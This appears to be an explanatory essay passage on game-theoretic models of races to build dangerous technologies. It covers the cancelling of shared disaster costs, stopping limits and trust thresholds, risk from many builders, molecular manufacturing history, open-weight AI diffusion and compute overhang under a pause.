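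Once both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, such as 0.3 if it is 0.3 ahead. At any higher level, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. The bottom row is an exception to the general pattern, since making both capabilities public is safer there than each team knowing only its own.

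All this concerns information about capability. Learning that a rival has stopped or kept to an agreed limit could have the opposite effect. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) on how changing what competitors know can promote cooperation.

### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

It seems natural that a large enough disaster would make everyone hold back. Tan argues that it may not. In Tan's model, two countries can each launch a dangerous technology. The leader pays C, and the follower gets a share S of the benefit if the launch is safe. A disaster costs each country D. On average, the two positions are worth

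leader: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − C

follower: S(1 − p)V − pD

The term pD is in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. If the winner takes everything, S is zero, and a country would rather lead than follow whenever V is more than C / (1 − p). That threshold is about $10.5 billion in the running example, however large D is.

Suppose the disaster would cost each country $300 billion. With V at $20 billion, a country that led would lose $6 billion on average, and a country that followed would lose $15 billion. Each would launch to avoid being second, although both would be better off if neither launched. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". It widens as D grows because a launch needs a larger benefit to break even, while the value at which a country starts to prefer leading to following stays the same.

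Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not strike first can expect to stay at peace if its rival is deterred too. The damage from a nuclear war therefore gives countries a reason only against striking, and greater damage deters them more.

The cancellation depends on a disaster being equally likely whoever launches and costing the leader and the follower the same. The follower's share of the benefit does not affect it, but a larger share raises the value at which a country prefers leading, so the pressure to launch is strongest when the winner takes everything. The argument also holds only if the rival is certain to launch when the country does not. Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither launches, and the value of another year of safety work. Under the combined rule, which includes that value, raising D from $100 billion to $300 billion with K at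 zero raises the yearly chance of being beaten that the government can tolerate from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent. Tan's result is best read as describing the last moments of a race, when the rival is about to launch and there is no time left to make the technology safer.

Abraham and colleagues do allow both sides to hold back. Their model has two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of coming first. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one has only a chance x of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

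A country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. If coming first is worth $20 billion more than coming second, and x is 30 per cent, the gain is $4 billion. If c is $3 billion, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than under mutual restraint. If c is $5 billion, neither country gains by being the first to break mutual restraint, so restraint is stable.

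But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. A country whose rival is accelerating bears c whatever it does, so c cancels out of its decision, as D does in Tan's model. A large shared danger can therefore sustain restraint between countries that already trust each other to hold back, but it can't create that trust. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, whereas Tan's model starts after it has begun.

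Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, each of which may produce AGI, while the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. In the case above where c is $3 billion, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. If there are many rounds instead, each country keeps to one pace throughout, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least $0.11 billion a round more than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least $1 billion. So restraint should be easier to maintain when AGI still looks distant, which is an argument for negotiating early.

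The model assumes that both countries agree about the size of the danger. If one thought the danger was small, it would speed up development, and the other would then have a strong reason to do the same.

Other writers think the danger itself can support cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would make both war between great powers and loss of control more likely, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

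### How far competitors go before they stop

Tan's countries make a single decision to launch, but AI developers advance in steps and could stop at any of them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the chance of one stays the same or grows as the technology advances. Once both stop, the danger ends and they continue to profit from what they have built.

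A firm advancing alone continues as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate of a disaster. For example, it continues if advancing raises its profits by 30 per cent a year and the hazard rate is 20 per cent a year.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh can put lower and upper limits on how far the technology goes. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its rival were equally far along and about to stop. Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see it and stop too.

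In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by 40 per cent a year. If the model's unit of time is a year, the lower limit comes after about 1.9 years, when the total chance of disaster has reached about 44 per cent, and the upper limit comes after about 3.5 years, when it has reached about 78 per cent. The paper's equilibrium for this example (a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by changing alone) is at the upper limit.

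Firms that can see each other stop therefore do not race forever, but they still take more risk than anyone else would consider careful, because they count only their own profits. Even a firm with no serious competitor would accept a high risk.

A greater danger lowers both limits, so it restrains competitors in this model, because the danger ends if both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the effect could reverse if the danger continued after both firms stopped, as a state risk does. Firms would then respond only to how fast the danger was growing. A high but constant danger would leave them less future profit to protect, so they would race for longer.

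### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Competitors may take time to notice that a firm has stopped, especially if the work is secret. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a disaster has a 63 per cent chance of happening in each year of racing. Each firm gets the equivalent of ten years of current profits if they all stop immediately, but only 1.2 years' worth if they race for ever. A firm that stopped alone and was never noticed would get 0.7 years' worth.

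If news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other firm, neither gains by stopping first, so both may race until disaster strikes, though both may also stop if each expects the other to. If it takes less time, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat past the upper limit. This overshoot is smaller when news travels faster.

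Firms would probably notice a rival's stop well within 15 years, so on these figures slow news alone would not cause an endless race. Distrust is a more serious problem. Suppose each firm might be a kind that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust is then the chance that the other firm is reasonable and would respond to a stop. If news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the other firm, the example has three zones.

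| Trust in the rival | What two reasonable firms do |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 9% | Neither ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or never stop, but neither will stop first |
| Above about 17% | They will probably stop, because stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out |

At 50 per cent trust, the chance that two reasonable firms race for ever is at most about 4 per cent.

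These thresholds are low because racing in this example is close to suicidal. If the yearly chance of disaster were 45 per cent instead of 63, the same formulas would require trust of about 38 per cent before either firm would stop. Competitors may therefore need more trust in each other to stop when a technology is moderately dangerous than when it is extremely dangerous.

Faster news can also make things worse. At 8 per cent trust, the two firms could stop together if news took three years to arrive. If it took one year, each would rather keep going until it had proof that the other had stopped, so neither would stop. If it took six months, stopping first would be worthwhile.

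### An experiment with a small race

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

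The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could lose everything, and the chance of this was proportional to how often they had chosen unsafe development. For a player who always chose it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

The analysis covers 338 people's choices from the second round onwards. They chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The data supported neither of the researchers' predictions, which were that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's appetite for risk would affect how often they chose unsafe development.

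The payoffs help explain why a 90 per cent risk deterred so few players. Against an opponent who always played safe, one unsafe choice in a nine-round game would turn a tie into a win, at only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. If both players always chose unsafe development, each would have a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The link was weaker (p = 0.057) in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, so it is hard to say how much players were reacting to each other.

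The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. In the fullest analyses, players who had fallen behind tended to make more unsafe choices, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. That result was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

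The experiment also does not test Tan's argument, because each player risked only their own winnings. A version in which one player's disaster wiped out both players' winnings would show whether people ignore a shared loss.

### Liability, shared prizes and visible stops

Tan's first remedy is a penalty that falls only on whoever launches. It does not cancel out, because the follower doesn't pay it. The penalty for a disaster has to be 2D, or $200 billion in the running example, to make the leader take account of the harm to both countries. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before a launch and lose it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

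A smaller deposit may be a stronger deterrent than Tan's formula suggests. The formula applies the penalty only if a disaster follows, but under Tan's proposal the developer would lose the deposit after any uncertified launch. In the running example, a certain loss of $10 billion would deter such a launch as much as a 5 per cent chance of losing $200 billion. Liability also needs an authority over every competitor, which is the harder problem. A country that penalised only its own developers would slow them but not the foreign rival.

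Sharing the prize makes coming second less bad. In Tan's model, the follower's share must be at least pD / (C + 2pD), which is 25 per cent in the running example and approaches half as the disaster gets larger. One way to arrange this is a windfall clause, a promise to share exceptional profits from AI.

But sharing the benefit does not reduce K. If K is $20 billion, a country would still be $10 billion better off leading than following, even with an equal split. A winner with overwhelming military power could also break its promise to share. Prize-sharing therefore looks more useful between companies that answer to the same courts than between hostile states. Reducing hostility would help in either case. For the two teams in the top row of the earlier table, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent when everyone's capability is public.

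Letting rivals see that development has stopped could help countries as well as companies. Abraham and colleagues argue that for countries to cooperate, each must be able to show that it is holding back, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Tan agrees that monitoring would ease tension early in a race, when it can confirm that the rival is far from success. Near the end, however, monitoring could show a country that it was about to lose and prompt it to launch an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

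Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest another precaution, having inspectors report whether each side is keeping to a limit without revealing how capable its systems are. That would be difficult for AI, since a limit on development may itself be a limit on capability.

Seeing what rivals do may not be enough to make competitors develop safely. In the experiment, players saw their opponent's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and still chose unsafe development more than half the time. They had no way to commit themselves to safe development, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop for good. If a firm could stop and later resume, the model's upper limit would no longer hold. A developer that halts a project but keeps its staff and computers can start again, so its rival has less reason to stop too.

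## Who can build the technology once it is cheap

So far the government in the invented programme has faced only one or a few rivals, because few groups can pay $10 billion. If the price keeps falling by 15 per cent a year, the same programme will cost $1 billion after about 15 years and $100 million after about 31. Most governments and many companies could afford $100 million. If any one of them could cause a disaster, the number of builders may matter more than which of them finishes first. Some people have therefore argued for developing a dangerous technology while it is still expensive and using the head start to set rules before others build it.

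### The 2003 argument for going early

Chris Phoenix, then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made this argument about molecular manufacturing in the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report (2003). The center was a small group that studied how the technology might affect the world.

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, would build large objects by steering molecules into chosen positions, where they would bond. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the engineer Eric Drexler's version. A desktop "nanofactory" would hold arrays of tiny machines that join molecules according to a data file, much as a 3D printer lays down plastic. It would run on common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and could make almost anything that industry makes now,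 including weapons. It could also make more nanofactories, and if each one copied itself every day, a single nanofactory would become a billion in a month.

Phoenix's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Someone will develop the technology, because armed forces would want it even if the public rejected it.
2. In 2003 a successful programme might take several years and billions of dollars. Ten years later $100 million might be enough, because chemistry, imaging and computer simulation improve every year.
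3. Many companies and countries could pay $100 million, so laboratories around the world would develop the technology, and controlling it would be almost impossible.
4. The last stage would be quick. A full nanofactory might follow within a year of the first machine that could build things molecule by molecule, which would leave no time to work out rules.
5. An international body to manage the technology might take more than ten years to design, fund and set up.
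6. The safest course may therefore be a single international development effort, which would have to begin soon.

Under this plan, people everywhere would get nanofactories with technical limits on their use. Phoenix and Treder (2003) argued in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* that a large, self-contained factory under central control would pose no danger in itself. Phoenix thought the plan might even allow arms control, but this and most of the argument depend on nations not developing the technology independently and in secret.

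### What happened to the price

Phoenix expected the price to fall steeply, from $2 billion to $100 million in ten years. That is a fall of about 26 per cent a year, compared with about 15 per cent for DNA sequencing between 1987 and 2002. People could measure the price of sequencing, but nobody had ever run a full molecular manufacturing programme, so Phoenix was guessing from progress in neighbouring fields.

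The cheap programmes did not appear. In *Running Out of Time*, an early conference report, Phoenix had written that the technology was possible within five years, or perhaps three with a real effort. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he estimated that the world was spending about $1 million a year on it, unless a secret project existed. Robert Freitas, another leading advocate, came to expect a 20-year effort costing about $1 billion, according to the Foresight Institute's *Advanced nanofactories in twenty years*. The 2015 overview reproduced in Coefficient Giving's *Atomically precise manufacturing* lists the cost of development as an open question.

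Experts disagreed about whether the technology was possible. According to GiveWell, a US National Academy of Sciences report identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast or accurately such factories would work. Drexler thought this disagreement was holding the field back, while the physicist Richard Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard.

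Fear of the technology may have held it back too. According to Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes on a conversation with the scientist Adam Marblestone, many researchers avoided the field because its association with speculation and alarm could have damaged their careers. Phoenix said that leaders of mainstream nanotechnology had opposed the idea because they worried that its perceived dangers would cost them government funding. If he was right, warnings about the technology unintentionally helped to delay it.

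One serious effort began at a Canadian company that prints banknotes. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces it to Nanofactory Corporation, a firm active by 2008 that the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project. In Research Money's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, a company spokesman said people had discussed the possibility since the 1950s but nobody had been prepared to pay for it. The Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reports that the company had about 70 people on the work and hoped to show within a year or two that it could be done.

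It took longer than that. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can now place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface, at about −269°C. The basic step worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). The hardest step, completing a second four-atom chain beside the first, worked in 27 of 32. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

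*Mechanosynthesis*, by Biostasis, a cryonics organisation with high hopes for the technology, acknowledges that this is far from a molecular factory. The machine performs one operation at a time and uses up its tools. If each step worked 93 per cent of the time, an object needing a hundred steps would come out perfect less than once in a thousand attempts, unless the builders could find and repair the errors.

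The Canadian budget was worth about US$170 million in 2019, well above the $100 million that Phoenix thought might pay for a complete programme by 2013. His price forecast was badly wrong. The technology may still become cheap, and the Canadian results make it look more possible than it did in 2003.

His forecast of the competition was also wrong. *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, listed countries with well-funded nanotechnology programmes and warned that they would not all slow down if one of them did. But most of that money went to work other than molecular manufacturing, such as new materials. The 2015 American budget had more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, yet GiveWell found no focused effort on molecular manufacturing anywhere. Anyone who estimated the rival hazard h from nanotechnology budgets would have put it far too high.

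The point about slow institutions has held up better. Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said in 2003 that a worldwide administration might take as long as twenty years to create. That is a good reason to start planning early, but a government can plan without starting a multibillion-dollar programme, and planning costs very little by comparison.

### Why Phoenix changed his mind

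By 2014 Phoenix preferred that hobbyists and academics develop the technology openly, which he thought was safer than a secret government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. According to GiveWell's notes, this reversed his earlier position. The secret programme might take as little as ten years, perhaps without any outsider noticing, while open development would be slower and more piecemeal.

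His main fear was war. A country whose factories could make new weapons at an exponential rate might soon have a decisive advantage. Another country might see this coming and attack first, to destroy the laboratories while it still could. Phoenix expected attack to be much easier than defence with these weapons. He also doubted that countries could deter each other as nuclear powers do, because the weapons would be so varied and change so fast. In the terms of the running example, K would be so large that countries might fight a war to avoid it.

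Open development would leave no country far ahead and give people time to adjust to each advance. It would also not be centered on the military.

The reversal is only partial. In 2003 Phoenix had recommended an international project, not a secret national one, and had already warned that an arms race might tempt someone to strike first. Open development also has the weakness that originally worried him, because if hobbyists can build the tools, almost anyone can. He suggested that experts first check whether the technology was too dangerous to develop openly.

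The 2003 plan has a more basic problem. Even if an international project had succeeded in 2010, chemistry and computing would have gone on improving, so a separate programme would still have come within reach of many countries. It might have come sooner, because they would have known that the technology worked. Phoenix said in 2014 that even a group's public claim to have a credible path could speed up the whole field. The early project would therefore have needed a way to stop later ones, or a reason for other countries not to want them.

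### The arithmetic of many builders

Suppose 5 groups can afford a programme when it costs $10 billion, and 500 can when it costs $100 million. Each group that runs a programme has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, whatever the others do. If all 5 run one, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If all 500 do, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent.

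Even five groups have a 50% chance of causing a disaster within 14 years. Keeping the number of builders small only delays a disaster, unless someone uses the extra time to make each programme safer.

The figure for 500 groups depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 500 groups, each with a 1% chance | 99% |
| 500 groups can afford it, but only 10 build it | 10% |
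| 500 groups, each with a 0.01% chance | 5% |
| 490 careful groups with a 0.01% chance and 10 reckless ones with a 10% chance | 67% |
| 500 groups, with an even chance that the technology is harmless and otherwise a 2% chance each | 50% |
| 500 groups whose disasters all have one shared cause, with a 1% chance of occurring | 1% |

In the bottom two rows, the groups' risks are linked. If nobody knows whether the technology can cause a disaster, that uncertainty applies to every group, and adding groups cannot push the total risk above 50 per cent. If every group relies on the same component and a disaster happens only when that component fails, 500 groups are no more likely to suffer one than a single group. But the failure would affect all of them at once, which could be much worse than one accident.

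Regulation can lower the total risk by reducing the number of builders or the danger from each. With 500 groups, it would have to make each one a hundred times safer to bring the total back to the 5 per cent posed by the original five. It also has to reach the reckless groups. In the row with ten of them, stopping those ten would cut the total from 67 to 5 per cent, while rules that only the careful groups obey would barely lower it.

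Safety research can offset some of the risk from having more builders. In this example, a hundredfold fall in cost brings a hundredfold rise in the number of builders, so the total chance of a disaster in a year stays at about 5 per cent if safety improves as fast as the cost falls. If s is 20 per cent, the 500 groups that can build the technology when it costs $100 million together have about a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year. That chance is 21 per cent if s is 10 per cent, and 66 per cent if s is 5 per cent. These figures assume that every builder learns about the research and uses it, which is least likely for the groups that cause most of the danger.

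The chance of at least one disaster is the right measure only if a single disaster would ruin everybody. For smaller accidents, the average number is more useful. It rises from one every twenty years to five a year, and the survivors would presumably become more careful after the first few.

### Three prices that fell

The history of other technologies shows how loosely price and number of builders can be related.

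| Technology | Earlier cost | Later cost | Who has access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enrichment | About $1.2 billion for the American wartime plants, or roughly $20 billion today | About $100 million for equipment that Libya had bought by 2003 | About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and 9 have |
| DNA made to order | Around $10 a base in 2000 | Under 10 cents a base by the late 2010s | Laboratories that a supplier accepts as customers |
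| AI that recognises images with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | Almost anyone with a computer |

Libya never got its enrichment equipment working, and it gave up the programme at the end of 2003. The price of the parts had fallen much more than the difficulty of making them work. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) put the number of countries that could build a nuclear weapon at 40. More than three-quarters of those countries have chosen not to build one. Stafford and Trager also note that observers at the start of the nuclear age expected dozens of nuclear states within a couple of decades.

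Many laboratories order DNA from a much smaller number of companies, and many of those companies check orders and customers before shipping. The price per base can therefore fall sharply without giving everyone access to the most dangerous sequences. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory weaken this check.

AI has become cheaper faster than either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the source of the image-recognition prices, gives two main causes. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost by about 72 per cent a year. At that pace a $10 billion programme would cost $100 million after less than four years,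 compared with 31 years for the invented programme.

Followers often do not have to pay even the reduced price. Some companies release open-weight models by publishing the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, tracks how far these models trail the best closed ones.

| Date of measurement | What was compared | How far open models trailed |
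| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The 2024 figures, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) quotes from an earlier Epoch AI report, use a different measure from the later ones, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and mid-2026, though at four months it is still very short. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In August 2025, it found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year.

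These models are also cheap to use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Only a few companies can train a model close to the best, but any one of them could supply such a model to everybody by publishing it. If ten companies could each publish a dangerous model, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so within a year, the chance that at least one would is 89 per cent. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

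### Cheaper computing also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues point out that cheaper computing has two effects: more groups can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Suppose one developer spends $10 billion on computing and another spends $100 million, and each dollar then becomes a hundred times more productive. The smaller developer can now build what the larger one built before, while the larger one can build what would previously have cost $1 trillion.

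The leading developers can stay ahead even as others gain the abilities their older models had, and dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models of whoever spends most. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing a few large developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Those developers can also warn everyone else about dangerous abilities before they spread. The leaders have tended to widen their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping some of their improvements secret.

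The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and small developers catch up. Something similar could happen with a dangerous ability. Once a cheap model can help someone do a particular kind of harm, a better model does not reduce the danger unless it can defend people against the cheap one.

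### Who would be in control

A developer that builds the technology early and alone may gain power over everyone else. Some people would accept that in order to have one builder instead of 500. With a single builder, the yearly chance of disaster in the invented case is only 1 per cent, but that excludes any harm the builder does on purpose. In the FAS Public Interest Report, Phoenix expected a first strike to end either in global domination or in a series of worsening wars. Phoenix also warned that people who could not get the technology's life-saving products would have a strong reason to steal or copy it, so a selfish monopoly might not last. Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, listed preventing a monopoly by any nation, bloc or company as one of five conditions for using the technology responsibly.

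If everyone waits until the technology is cheap, no single country can set the rules, and an agreement has to cover hundreds of groups, some of them secret. Phoenix thought that once weapons made by nanofactories were widespread, preventing guerrillas from using them would require continuous surveillance of whole populations.

An international project is meant to avoid both outcomes. It works best if it begins before countries have large programmes of their own, because, as Phoenix noted, a country with an established programme has less reason to join. But countries then have to agree on it while the danger is still hypothetical, and they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy even after Hiroshima. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly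 because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

Stafford and Trager study a more modest arrangement, in which the leader in a race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous ones. In their model, two countries build up knowledge, each new technology may harm both of them, and the first to reach a major milestone gains a large advantage.

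They find that sharing knowledge can succeed where paying the laggard fails. A laggard that accepts yearly payments and stops its research will eventually fall too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader will then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so both sides have a reason to keep their word. Such a deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

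When the prize for coming first is large, the deal still works only if the lagging country is neither too close nor too far behind. A country that is far behind has nothing to bargain with, and one that is very close would presumably rather try to win.

Stafford and Trager's real example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons. They think this help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do so. They accept that other things mattered, including nuclear powers' promises to protect their allies, and that some critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology. The treaty also deals with governments, which have territory to inspect and need electricity. Such a bargain would be much harder to strike with 500 groups that included small companies and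 people who wanted to do harm.

If the technology is going to spread anyway, the leaders can use the interval before it does to build defences. Pilz and colleagues give the example of using the best models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. The interval begins when the leader discovers the danger, so a developer gains time by telling the government at once and delaying its own release. The time needed depends on the defence. If a repair takes a year to reach most computers and open models trail by six months, attackers have six months to exploit computers that haven't been repaired.

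Publishing a security fix can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned public security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes quickly, as well as find flaws before attackers do.

Pilz and colleagues expect some fields, such as biotechnology, to favour the attacker so heavily that better models may not be enough for defence. They advise governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of dangerous abilities in these fields before those abilities appear.

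### Has being first ever stopped others from following?

In the main historical cases, building a weapon first did not by itself stop others from building it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union built its own. The Soviet Union also followed the United States in building a hydrogen bomb, as York describes in his study of that race. Britain, France and China later built both weapons.

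Some countries have tried to stop followers by force. Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq then moved to a larger, secret enrichment programme, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

Because they were first, the early nuclear powers could promise to defend their allies and share civilian technology, which probably helped keep the number of nuclear states at 9 instead of 40. This is the best evidence for Phoenix's idea that an early developer can shape what comes later. But nuclear weapons require material that is hard to produce and hide. A nanofactory that could copy itself would be much harder to contain, because a thief who stole one could use it to make more.

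In other fields, the leader has often made it easier for others to follow. Celera, for example, nearly overtook the public genome project with the help of the project's own data. In AI, developers of open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders.

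## Whether a pause makes the later jump larger

Governments could try to gain time by agreeing to pause development of a dangerous technology for a few years. But if building it keeps getting cheaper during the pause, developers may advance much faster when they start again. Writers on AI use the term "overhang" for the unused capacity that builds up during a pause.

During a pause in AI development, chip makers can improve their hardware, so a dollar buys more computing, and researchers can improve their methods, so the same computing produces a more capable system. Companies and investors may also have more money to spend on large systems. All three changes would make development faster after the pause. Development would also be harder to predict, because nobody would have built the systems in between and more groups could afford to take part.

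Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. It can be measured in factors of ten of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

Other writers use "overhang" differently, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* advises people to define the term or avoid it. *Computing Overhang*, an Alignment Forum reference entry, applies it to new algorithms that get far more out of existing computers. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) uses it to mean that the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software. devrandom estimates that the computers that trained the first human-level system could run millions of copies of it at once, which would be true with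 or without a pause.

### How the argument developed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used overhang as a reason to worry about better chips. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary, he argued that the more hardware existed when machine intelligence arrived, the faster it would improve and the less time people would have to respond. More hardware would also give small projects, which he thought less likely to care about safety, a better chance of success.

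One reader in the discussion *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would have used any cheap hardware that helped long before they reached human-level AI. This objection would not apply under a ban on large systems, because developers would then have a reason to leave the hardware unused.

OpenAI later used overhang as an argument for speed. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. A passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, an online discussion of the essay, adds that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave less of an overhang.

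One reader disputed this, pointing out that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have used all the computing they could buy, so the overhang would be large. Another noted that Altman was later raising money to make more AI chips, which seemed inconsistent with worrying about spare computing. The essay did say that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of training compute.

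In 2026, Bostrom applied the argument to pauses in a list of ways they could backfire. Hardware and methods might keep improving during a pause, and the explosive advances afterwards might be riskier than steady progress. The world would also have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous systems could run on consumer hardware, which would make them ungovernable. He does not say how likely either outcome is.

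A pause that became permanent would produce no jump, unless someone evaded it. As Stein-Perlman points out, overhang matters only if a limit suddenly disappears or developers evade it.

Evading a pause gets easier as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a government that monitors large clusters of chips and forbids training runs above a certain size. The government has to keep lowering that limit as dangerous systems need less computing. Eventually developers can train them on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, this kind of control would probably be impossible.

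### How fast AI gets cheaper

Hardware accounts for the smaller part of the fall in cost. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years from 2006 to 2021, which means it grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Better methods contribute more, but estimates of how much vary widely. Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed level of ability. If the amount needed falls to a third, methods have improved threefold.

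In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways of estimating this. The first is to pick a level of ability, find AI models that reached it with less and less computing, and fit a line through them. Each line is based on only a handful of models, and some give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. The second is to fit a statistical model to computing, ability and release date together. The result depends on the statistical model's assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. Ho made that assumption in an earlier paper and accepts that it could have badly distorted that paper's result.

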